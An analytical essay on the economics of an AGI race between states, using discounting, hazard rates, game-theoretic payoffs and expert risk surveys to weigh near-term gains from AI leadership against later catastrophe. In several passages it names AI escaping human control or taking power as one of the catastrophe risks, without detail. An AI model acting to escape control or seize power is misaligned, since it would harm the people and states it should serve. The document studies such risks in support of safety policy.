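# Near-term gains from AI leadership, later catastrophe, and states' interest in cooperating on safety

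## How delay enters the choice between racing and restraint

A government that wants its country to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) can race, pushing development as fast as money, chips and talent allow and putting safety second. Or it can choose restraint, which in most current proposals means pacing, that is, developing AI no faster than safety research and institutions can keep up with. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. Whoever builds it first may gain markets, military advantage and influence over technical standards. But a race may also raise the chance of a catastrophe that would harm the winner too, such as AI escaping human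 control or a war between great powers.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to make slowing down possible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that the signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown to be ready but did not ask for an immediate one. They named competition as the obstacle. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. President Trump sided with competition on 13 September 2026, shortly before talks with China's president. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, quote him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that those who warn about AI bring up "things that won't happen".

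Those remarks contain the premise that the gains from leading are near and fairly certain, while the catastrophe is later and may never come. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who oppose racing, grant parts of this premise in *Against racing to AGI*. They accept for the sake of argument that if well-behaved AGI brings great benefits, it is better to have them early, and they add that some catastrophic risks could materialise long after AGI arrives. They also list a risk that conflicts with the premise because it would come before the gains. A state that expects its rival to gain total dominance through AGI has a reason to start a preventive war.

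If AI leadership brings gains soon and any catastrophe comes later, a government that gives early gains more weight than late losses will have less interest in restraint than if it ignored timing. The size of this effect can be calculated, mostly with standard methods from public finance.

### Present value and discounting

Suppose someone promises a payment of $100 in ten years. At 3% interest, $74 in the bank today would grow to about the same sum, so the promise is worth about $74 now. That is its present value. The 3% is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a decision-maker reduces the weight of later gains and losses, and 0.74 is the discount factor, the weight left after ten years. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), guidance for US federal agencies, gives the formula:

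discount factor = 1 / (1 + i)^t

where i is the discount rate and t the number of years. At 3% the factor is 0.41 after thirty years and 0.23 after fifty. At 7%, the circular's base rate, it is 0.13 and 0.03. Losses shrink in the same way as gains, so at 7% a loss of $100 fifty years away weighs about as much as a loss of $3 today. Whether a rate meant for roads and buildings suits deaths or the survival of a state is a separate and much harder question.

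### Uncertainty and delay

A catastrophe from racing is uncertain and, by assumption, delayed, and people tend to confuse the two. Probability and delay each reduce the expected present value of a loss by a separate factor. Suppose a loss of 1,000 in some unit of national welfare. At a 3% discount rate, a 50% chance of that loss in forty years has an expected present value of 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.307, or about 153. A 15% chance of the same loss tomorrow comes to 150. A government that follows this arithmetic should spend about the same to avoid either.

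The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to weight each outcome by its probability and, in general, not to adjust the discount rate for a project's special risks. This is a good rule because it keeps analysts from implicitly assuming, without evidence, that a catastrophe is less likely the later it comes. An analyst who raises the rate from 3% to 7% because the catastrophe seems speculative divides its weight by about three if it is thirty years away and by almost seven if it is fifty years away.

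A possible catastrophe often has no single date to discount from, so the usual tool is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard of 2% a year gives about an 18% chance of catastrophe within ten years and a 64% chance within fifty. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a hazard rate to model an AI race between two firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The hazard is zero while the most advanced AI is at or below a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. Above the threshold, the hazard is positive and stays the same or rises as the AI moves further above it. The chance of surviving to a given date is e^(−H), where H is the hazard accumulated up to that date. If capabilities are already above the threshold when a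 pause begins, the risk continues until safety research catches up.

If a loss L has a constant hazard rate h and is discounted at rate r, both compounded continuously, its expected present value is L × h / (h + r). With a hazard rate of 2% a year and a discount rate of 3%, that is 40% of L. Discounting L from the average waiting time, here fifty years, gives only 22%. This is too low because the loss could come much sooner, and early dates account for most of the expected present value.

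*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives one indication of how much delay alone can matter. It calculates the risk of extinction that a benevolent planner for all humanity would accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 30% a year. At a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts an immediate risk of up to 0.28%, or up to 1.2% if almost all of the risk lies fifty years ahead. The second limit is a little over four times the first, which is about what fifty years of discounting at 3% would produce by itself.

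### The effective stake

A state's interest in mutual restraint can now go into one line:

effective stake = (discount factor at the date of catastrophe × reduction in its probability × size of loss) − (discount factor at the date of the gains × gains given up)

Two of these terms are easy to get wrong. The reduction in probability is the chance of catastrophe if both rivals race minus the chance if both hold back, so it excludes the risk that would remain under restraint. The gains given up are only those the state would lose through restraint. Most of the benefits of AI might still arrive under restraint, only later, so an estimate that weighs the whole value of AI against the catastrophe is biased towards racing.

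Whether a state's stake in cooperating on safety is positive or negative depends on the timing gap, the number of years between the gains from AI leadership and the catastrophe. Postponing both by ten years shrinks the stake without changing its sign, but widening the gap can turn it from positive to negative.

A positive stake means that a state would prefer both sides holding back to both racing. Whether the state would hold back if it could count on its rival's restraint depends partly on the temptation to race, which is what it expects to gain by racing while its rival holds back, before counting the catastrophe cost. That gain can be much larger than what the state would get if both raced. So a state can have a large stake in mutual restraint and still do better by breaking it.

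### Three kinds of strategic situation

Game theorists classify such situations by the order of the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing, which they go on to dispute, by giving a state a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone, though only the order of these numbers matters. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the highest growth but the two end up sabotaging each other.

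In a coordination game, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and racing if the other races. Mutual restraint is then stable once both sides expect it, so the difficulty is creating that expectation. Abraham and colleagues' model of the race can produce either game, depending on how the harm from a catastrophe compares with the advantage of racing alone.

The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the more popular label, although it treats the classic nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs should determine the label, and they depend on the discount rate, as an invented example shows. In the example, a state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe thirty years from now, and racing by either side or both raises the probability of that catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Compared with mutual restraint, the state gains 40 in year five if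 both sides race, gains 120 if it races alone, and loses 40 if it holds back alone.

| Present value for the state | No discounting | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | −80 | +21 | +59 |
| Both race | −160 | −48 | +2 |
| It holds back alone | −240 | −117 | −55 |
| Effective stake | 160 | 48 | −2 |
| Situation, if the rival is alike | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma | No shared interest in restraint |

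Only the discount rate changes from column to column. With no discounting, neither state wants to break mutual restraint. At 3%, each has a stake of 48 in keeping it but would gain 21 by breaking it. At 7%, the stake is slightly negative, so the two states have nothing to gain from cooperating.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that, in its model, a larger shared loss widens the range of conditions under which rational states race. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that a higher hazard favours pacing. The two models differ in the prize, among other things. The first is close to winner-takes-all, with little left for whoever comes second, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model both firms' profits rise when they advance together. Judging whether a larger loss would discourage racing therefore requires some view of what the runner-up gets.

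### Could one state do it alone?

The economics of shared goods suggests a more hopeful possibility. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) defines a privileged group as one in which at least one member gains so much from a shared good that it would provide the good even if it had to bear the full cost. A lower risk of catastrophe is a shared good, so a state with an enormous amount to lose might pay for safety without an agreement or any help from its rival.

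Discounting could stop a state from funding safety research on its own. Suppose a state can spend 60 today on research that it shares with everyone, and that this cuts the probability of a catastrophe in thirty years by 10 percentage points. If the state would lose 1,000 in the catastrophe, the research avoids an expected loss of 100, so without discounting the state should pay for it. At an annual discount rate of 3%, the avoided loss is worth only 41 today, and the state should keep its money. The loss would have to be almost 50% larger before the state would fund the research alone.

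The states then become what Olson called an intermediate group, which may or may not provide the good, and never does so without some coordination. Even when each member's stake is large enough that it would gain by providing the good alone, each may wait for another to do so, though Olson doubted that they would all keep making that mistake forever. Restraint also differs from research because, if one racing state is enough to cause the danger, as in the table, a state that holds back alone gives up the gains from racing without reducing the risk.

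It is unclear how often discounting is what stops a state from providing safety measures. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more government spending on preventing catastrophes than there is now, even without giving special importance to the distant future. If they are right, some measures are worth funding at ordinary discount rates, and governments neglect them for other reasons.

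### The order of the estimate

The analyst first estimates the gain from leading, minus what restraint would still deliver, and the year in which that gain would arrive. The analyst then estimates the loss the state would suffer in a catastrophe, the probability that racing adds, and a date or hazard rate. Discounting both to present values and taking the difference gives the effective stake. To find out which game the rivals are in, the analyst also needs to estimate the temptation to race and the loss from holding back alone. These steps cover a single decision, but a real race runs over many years in which each state can watch the other and respond, so the analyst next checks whether the prospect of later rounds changes the answer. The analyst repeats the exercise for the United States and China separately, since they may expect different gains, losses or dates. Finally, the analyst considers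 which inputs an agreement could change, above all how soon cooperation would bring benefits.

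## Estimating the gain from leading and when it arrives

When estimating the gain from leading, an analyst should count only what racing adds beyond restraint. The most common error is to count all of AI's benefits. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI permanently adds 10 a year to a country's income, starting in year five if both rivals race and in year eight if both show restraint. At a 3% discount rate, the whole stream from racing is worth 296 today. But racing adds only the income of years five, six and seven, which is worth 25. An analyst who weighs 296 against the cost of catastrophe therefore overstates the gain almost twelvefold. At 7% the overstatement is about fivefold (109 against 20), because a higher rate shrinks the value of distant years most, and income in those years is the same on both paths.

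Racing can also change who leads, so an estimate of the gain has to include the chance of losing. If leading is worth 100 to a state, trailing is worth −100, and its chance of leading is 60%, then a mutual race brings an expected gain of 20. At even odds the expected gain is zero, however large the stakes. A state that would have kept an existing lead under restraint does worse by racing, because it gives up a certain 100 for an expected 20. A state's odds improve if its rival holds back, which is one reason the temptation to race can be much larger than the gain from a mutual race. In Abraham and colleagues' model for RAND, a state likewise weighs the perceived risks against the perceived benefit of moving first, rather than the benefit of having AI at all.

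### Returns today and how long they last

Some economic gains are arriving now. Companies charge for access to their best models, and according to the newsletter Interconnects, many people still pay for the most intelligent one even though cheaper models have improved. The companies would make many of those sales under pacing too, so leadership adds only the premium that customers pay for the best model until a cheaper one can do the same work. The size of that premium depends on how quickly followers catch up.

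Most of the evidence on catching up concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Their lag behind the best closed models, which only the developer can run, shows roughly how long a capability stays exclusive. Once an open model matches that capability, a rival state can use it without building a model of its own. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026 on an index of general capability. According to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the best open model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model was 177 days behind.

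Other tests give longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results would put it only two months behind. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because it committed to its set of tests in advance and some of the questions were not public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a longer lag on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). All these comparisons cover released models, so they would miss a lead that a company has only in unreleased ones.

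A lead of less than a year can still be profitable if the leader keeps renewing it. Interconnects describes open models as in perpetual catch-up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. But once an open model can do a task, the price of that task may collapse. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared the costs of two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. The saving is much smaller against cheap American models. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The economic gain from a short lead is therefore near and fairly certain, but it comes as a series of temporary premiums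 and is far smaller than the value of AI to the economy.

### Military and political gains

The easiest military gain to observe is in cyber operations. AISI found that the leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) reported a lag near the top of AISI's newer range. Closed models still have a clear lead. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, significantly below the newest frontier models. A leading state can use the interval to find and repair its own weaknesses or to exploit a rival's. This gain is immediate and fairly certain, but each new capability stays exclusive for only some months.

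Advocates of racing usually have a much larger military gain in mind: the power to defeat or coerce a nuclear-armed rival. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would provide this power in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A disarming first strike would require an enormous number of things to go right in an operation the attacker could never rehearse. Even if the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. A rival that can still destroy some of those cities is dangerous to invade, however capable the attacker's drones are. If Fearon is right, this gain is unlikely, and it would come well after AGI because the leader would still have to turn its better AI into weapons and defences.

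Leaders may believe otherwise, and they act on what they believe. In the same volume, Karl Mueller warns that a state might attack a rival's AGI programme because it fears a first strike that is technically impossible. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises on how the US government should respond to AGI, in which the participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Analysts should therefore use the gain that leaders perceive when predicting what a government will do, and the best available estimate of the gain when advising it.

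Political gains include influence over technical standards and over which country's systems others adopt. These gains could come within a few years, as governments and companies choose suppliers, but the state with the best model may not get them. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If buyers prefer a good model at a low price, some of this influence goes to the follower, and a state cannot secure it by racing at the frontier.

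### When a temporary lead becomes lasting

The gains so far are modest or doubtful. The strongest economic argument for racing is that an early lead might compound until no rival could catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models how this could happen between a leading bloc and a follower once AGI can replace human labour. In this model, the leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedbacks between AI quality, use and investment widen its lead faster than the follower can close it.

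The model tracks a gap in technology (how good each bloc's AI is), a gap in deployment (how widely its economy uses AI) and a gap in hardware (the chips, data centres and power available to run it). In simplified form:

change in technology gap = head start + λₓ × technology gap + β × usable deployment gap

change in deployment gap = head start + λ_z × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap − hardware bottleneck

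change in hardware gap = head start + λ_h × hardware gap + μ × income gap

A negative λ means a gap tends to close as the follower imitates, buys and builds. For example, at λₓ = −0.14 the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. The terms ρ, β and μ widen gaps. Better AI is worth using more widely (ρ), and wider use yields data and experience that improve the AI (β). Better AI and wider use both raise the leader's income, some of which pays for more hardware (μ). The bottleneck slows deployment when there is too little hardware to support it.

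When hardware is plentiful, a lead can grow without further outside help once β × ρ exceeds λₓ × λ_z. If both gaps would otherwise close at a rate of 0.2 a year, values of β and ρ just above 0.2 are enough. Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead, because the richer bloc can afford to expand its capacity faster.

AI that speeds up its own improvement is a more direct route to dominance. In that case λₓ is positive, so a technology gap widens by itself. Many advocates of racing expect this "intelligence explosion."

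Nobody knows most of these values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn evenly from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Half of the runs had fast capital, where investment quickly followed productivity, and half had slow capital, where each bloc built up capital gradually from savings. The table shows the percentage of runs with each result.

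| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below hundredfold by year 20 | Hundredfold income gap by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
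| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

A hundredfold gap after twenty years means the leader's income has grown about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In runs where the gap widened but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader ended up only about 30% richer on average. The gap closes in about 20% of runs, however long the head start. The length of the head start mainly affects how soon a widening gap becomes extreme.

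The figures 45.8% and 62.0% are shares of the parameter values that Sytsma chose to try, not probabilities of dominance. The range for λₓ runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs assume self-improving AI from the start, and all of those runs diverge. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) assumed self-improving AI. The gap appeared in nearly 80% of runs with that assumption and in about 5% of the roughly 1,500 runs without it. The overall share therefore depends mostly on how often the analyst assumes self-improvement, and a narrower range for λₓ could have produced a very different figure.

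Sytsma also tested whether a follower could prevent the hundredfold gap by acting once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong programme to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and research succeeded in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of the cases with it. Programmes that started earlier worked better. A state that counts on slow accumulation to make its lead permanent should therefore expect its rival to interfere.

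The results do not directly measure the gain from leading. Sytsma compares a leader with a follower, but estimating the effective stake requires comparing racing with restraint. The ratio of incomes can also grow because the follower stagnates, even if the leader gets no richer. If racing lengthens the head start from 3 to 24 months, the share of hundredfold gaps in the fast-capital runs rises by about 16 percentage points. Even within the model, the marginal-gain rule attributes only that increase to the longer lead.

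The model also leaves out misuse, loss of control, and alignment failure, in which AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. The leader in these runs always keeps control of its AI. Sytsma states this limit and does not claim that dominance would be good or bad for anyone.

### Large gains also come late

The runs with self-improving AI that reached a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average, and the others generally took longer. Those years are counted from the start of the lead in AGI, so any wait for AGI is additional. A government cannot count lasting dominance as a near-term gain like this year's software sales. Discounting at 7% a year also cuts the value of a gain ten years away by about half.

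A delay in the gains from racing can change the game the two states face. In the earlier example, the catastrophe came in year thirty and the gains in year five, and at a 7% discount rate the states had nothing to gain from cooperating. If the same gains come in year fifteen instead, the effective stake rises from −2 to about +12, while a state that races alone still gains about 17. The two states are then in a prisoner's dilemma.

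Delay also leaves more time for a catastrophe to occur before the gain arrives. At a 3% discount rate, a gain due in year ten keeps 74% of its value, and a constant 2% yearly hazard of catastrophe lowers that to 61%. The analyst should make this adjustment only if the estimated loss from catastrophe excludes the future gains the state would forfeit. Otherwise, the same loss is counted twice.

### Does winning bring domination?

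Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against the interest of every state, including the likely winner, and that it raises the risks more than its advocates admit. If a race doubles the pace of development, for example, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it, so they learn less about safety at every level. Legislation, international agreements and other safeguards cannot speed up to match. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would rather states used enforceable agreements, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, to keep rivals from racing.

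They also think the gain from leading is smaller than it looks. Advocates expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination. But if AI improves step by step, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can stay close by training their own models on the outputs of the leader's, or by stealing the leader's model outright. AI companies are at about level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where the top level means holding off the best-resourced states. A rival that feared domination might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

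Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and, because of the greater risks, lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. Racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. The reasons for a reduction are good, but they do not establish its size, and the two themselves call the update crude. If the payoff for racing alone were 3.5, the prisoner's dilemma would remain.

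Their argument also supports raising the payoff for holding back alone, which they leave at 0. As they note in passing, losing is less bad if the winner cannot dominate. If this payoff rose above 1, a state would lose nothing by holding back, even against a racing rival. The payoff matters most when the rival is certain to race, and they take no position on what a state should do in that case.

People who expect leads to compound reply that an advantage can grow even if the lag stays short. Sytsma draws on estimates by Eth and Davidson that software progress has recently been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, and that automated research could cut this to one or two months. At today's pace, a follower six months behind trails by the equivalent of a factor of two in computing power. The same lag would mean a factor of eight if the doubling took two months, and 64 if it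 took one. A lead can also compound more slowly. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may learn directly from their users' feedback in a way that open models cannot, and that revenue attracts further investment.

Measured lags so far give little support to the view that an intelligence explosion would raise the gain from leading. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and AISI found the gap in hacking ability narrowing. But these measurements cannot rule out an intelligence explosion, because lags might look much the same in the years just before one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the view better by arguing that people are most likely to lose control of AI during very fast, self-driven progress, and then no state has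 the advantage. An analyst who assumes an intelligence explosion in order to raise the gain from leading should therefore also raise the probability of catastrophe.

An analyst can estimate the near-term gain and the chance of dominance separately. Suppose that racing has a 90% chance of bringing a premium of 10 in year two, and that it raises the chance of lasting dominance, worth 500 in year fifteen, by 8 percentage points. At a 3% annual discount rate, the expected premium is worth 8.5 today and the added chance of dominance is worth 25.7. At 7%, they are worth 7.9 and 14.5. Even at the higher rate, almost two-thirds of the estimated gain comes from the added chance of dominance, which is distant and speculative. Halving the estimated increase to 4 points would cut the total by about a third.

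## Estimating the loss from catastrophe and when it would come

The analyst compares the gain from leading with the expected loss from racing, which is the extra probability of catastrophe that racing causes multiplied by the size of the loss to the state. Discounting that loss also requires a date for the catastrophe. Published figures exist for all of these inputs, but few measure exactly what the calculation needs.

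### The probability that racing adds

The calculation needs the amount by which racing raises the risk of catastrophe, but, as with the gains, it is easy to use the total instead. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% when states race and 7% when they hold back, restraint avoids 3 percentage points of risk. An analyst who enters 10% therefore overstates the expected loss more than threefold. Some risk remains under restraint because slower development can still go wrong, and because criminals and other states can misuse AI that already exists.

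Headline estimates of catastrophic risk often cover only fast development, with no comparable estimate for a slower path. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. Without an estimate for the slower path, readers cannot tell how much slowing down would reduce that risk.

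The most useful recent evidence on the difference comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Respondents estimated how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. They did so for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

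| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 0.92 | 4 | 8 |

The 8 points in the last column are much closer to the right input than the 10% above them, but they are still only a stand-in, because the two scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses, not in what the United States and China do. If restraint by both countries moved the world only halfway from rapid progress to slow, it might avoid about 4 of those points.

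The question also covers only catastrophes that AI causes directly, so it may miss a war that a race provokes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state which races may be overtaken, trigger a war, or lose control of AI altogether. War and loss of control belong in the loss from catastrophe. The gain from leading already includes the danger of being overtaken, as the chance of losing the race, so including it here would count it twice.

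Some estimates are yearly rates, which are easier to use. In a separate study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and laboratory biology about the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. By that estimate, the capabilities would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk. A race is responsible for that whole increase only in the years before the same capabilities would have arrived without it.

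### What the surveys asked

Surveys of catastrophic risk differ so much in wording that their results are not interchangeable. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that four versions of the question got similar answers, with a median of 5% in most cases and 10% in one.

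Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) set a far lower threshold for catastrophe in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing those of others. The Forecasting Research Institute has also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to see whether discussion would narrow their disagreement.

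| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers, out of 2,778 in the whole survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, group of opponents | 22 experts and forecasters | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% among the concerned, 0.12% among the sceptics |
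| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Standing panel of experts | AI directly causes the deaths of over 10% of people | By 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | 272 experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or global collapse of democracy and civil rights | Five years | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks if nobody acts |

The probability and the size of the loss have to describe the same event. The last row concerns a loss of $100 billion, which is less than half a percent of what the United States produces in a year. Multiplying that row's probability by the loss from extinction would give a huge and meaningless number.

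The Delphi results help in estimating how much of the risk could be removed. The University of Queensland (2026), which took part in the study, reports that the number of risks above 10% falls from 18 to 5 if the world adopts pragmatic mitigations. But the count drops by one whether a risk falls from 11% to 9% or from 40% to 1%, so it doesn't show how much the mitigations would lower the probabilities.

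Estimates depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not typical, and the researchers who choose to answer a survey about it may not be typical either.

Because the estimates vary so widely, the choice between median and mean also matters. Reports usually quote the median, but an expected loss depends on the mean. An analyst who thinks each of the 1,321 researchers is equally likely to be right would use the mean probability of 16.2%, more than three times the median. Treating the concerned group and the sceptics as equally likely to be right gives about 10%, almost all of it from the concerned group. A small chance that the pessimists are right can therefore account for most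 of the expected loss from catastrophe.

### The size of the loss to one state

Government economists put a money value on deaths by estimating what people will pay to avoid a small risk of dying. They ask people directly, or look at what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This sum is called the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of about this size.

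If a catastrophe killed a tenth of the 330 million people in the United States, and each life were valued at $10 million, the loss would be $330 trillion, or almost twelve years of national output. No country could pay that, and the figure is useful only for valuing small changes in the probability of the catastrophe, not as a price for the whole event. A one-percentage-point increase in that probability adds 0.1 percentage points to each American's risk of death. That added risk is valued at $10,000 per person, or $3.3 trillion for the country.

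This method does not count deaths abroad, although a government may care about them. It also does not count the loss if AI takes power from people without killing many of them. Governments may care about that most of all, since they would be the first to lose power.

Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They start from published estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, or about 17% combined. However, they value only the risk that the package would remove, which they put at no less than 0.1 percentage points over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of fewer than 9 billion, so the reduction saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a cautious $7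 million per life, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. The package would cost less than $400 billion.

Their result depends on the 0.1-point figure, which is a judgement. On the same cautious assumptions, the package's benefits would fall below its cost if it removed less than about 0.06 points. They think 0.5 points is more likely. With that figure, an $11.8 million value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits exceed $8 trillion. But AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the package's result shows little about AI measures alone. The calculation also omits the largest loss from restraint, which is the gain from leading that a state gives up.

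If the reduction in risk in their example cost $1 trillion instead, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but still worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill. In Olson's terms, the United States could form a privileged group at the original, lower price but would need partners at $1 trillion.

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much consumption an average American should give up for safety. In the main case, a 1% risk of extinction arrives once, in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. A 40-year-old's remaining life is worth $10 million now and will be worth $7.5 million in ten years, because a quarter of the remaining forty years will have passed. After light discounting, that is about 120 times yearly consumption.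 Half of 1% of 120 is 0.6, so removing half of the risk would be worth 60% of a year's income.

Since each additional dollar buys less safety, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including an extinction risk between 0% and 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

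Delaying the risk changes these results surprisingly little. In the model, optimal safety spending is 16.9% of GDP a year if the risk arrives in five years, and 10.2% a year, over a period four times as long, if it arrives in twenty. One reason is that Jones discounts at only about 1% a year. The model has no rival state, so it cannot show how much a state would spend on safety while another is racing.

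None of these calculations depends on concern for future generations. Jones gives them no weight in the main case, and counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion includes some benefits to Americans not yet born, but the benefits to those already alive, about $517 billion, still exceed the cost.

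### How much risk growth is worth

An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in a journal in 2024), instead examines how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In the simplest version of its model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. People should keep using it until the value of a year of life rises from its current level of about six times yearly consumption to ten times, which is the ratio of growth to risk.

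How long people should use the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as they get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3. At γ = 1 and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should use the AI for forty years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, still at γ = 1, they should stop immediately. At γ = 2 and a 1% yearly risk, they should stop after four and a half years, by which point the total risk is 4%.

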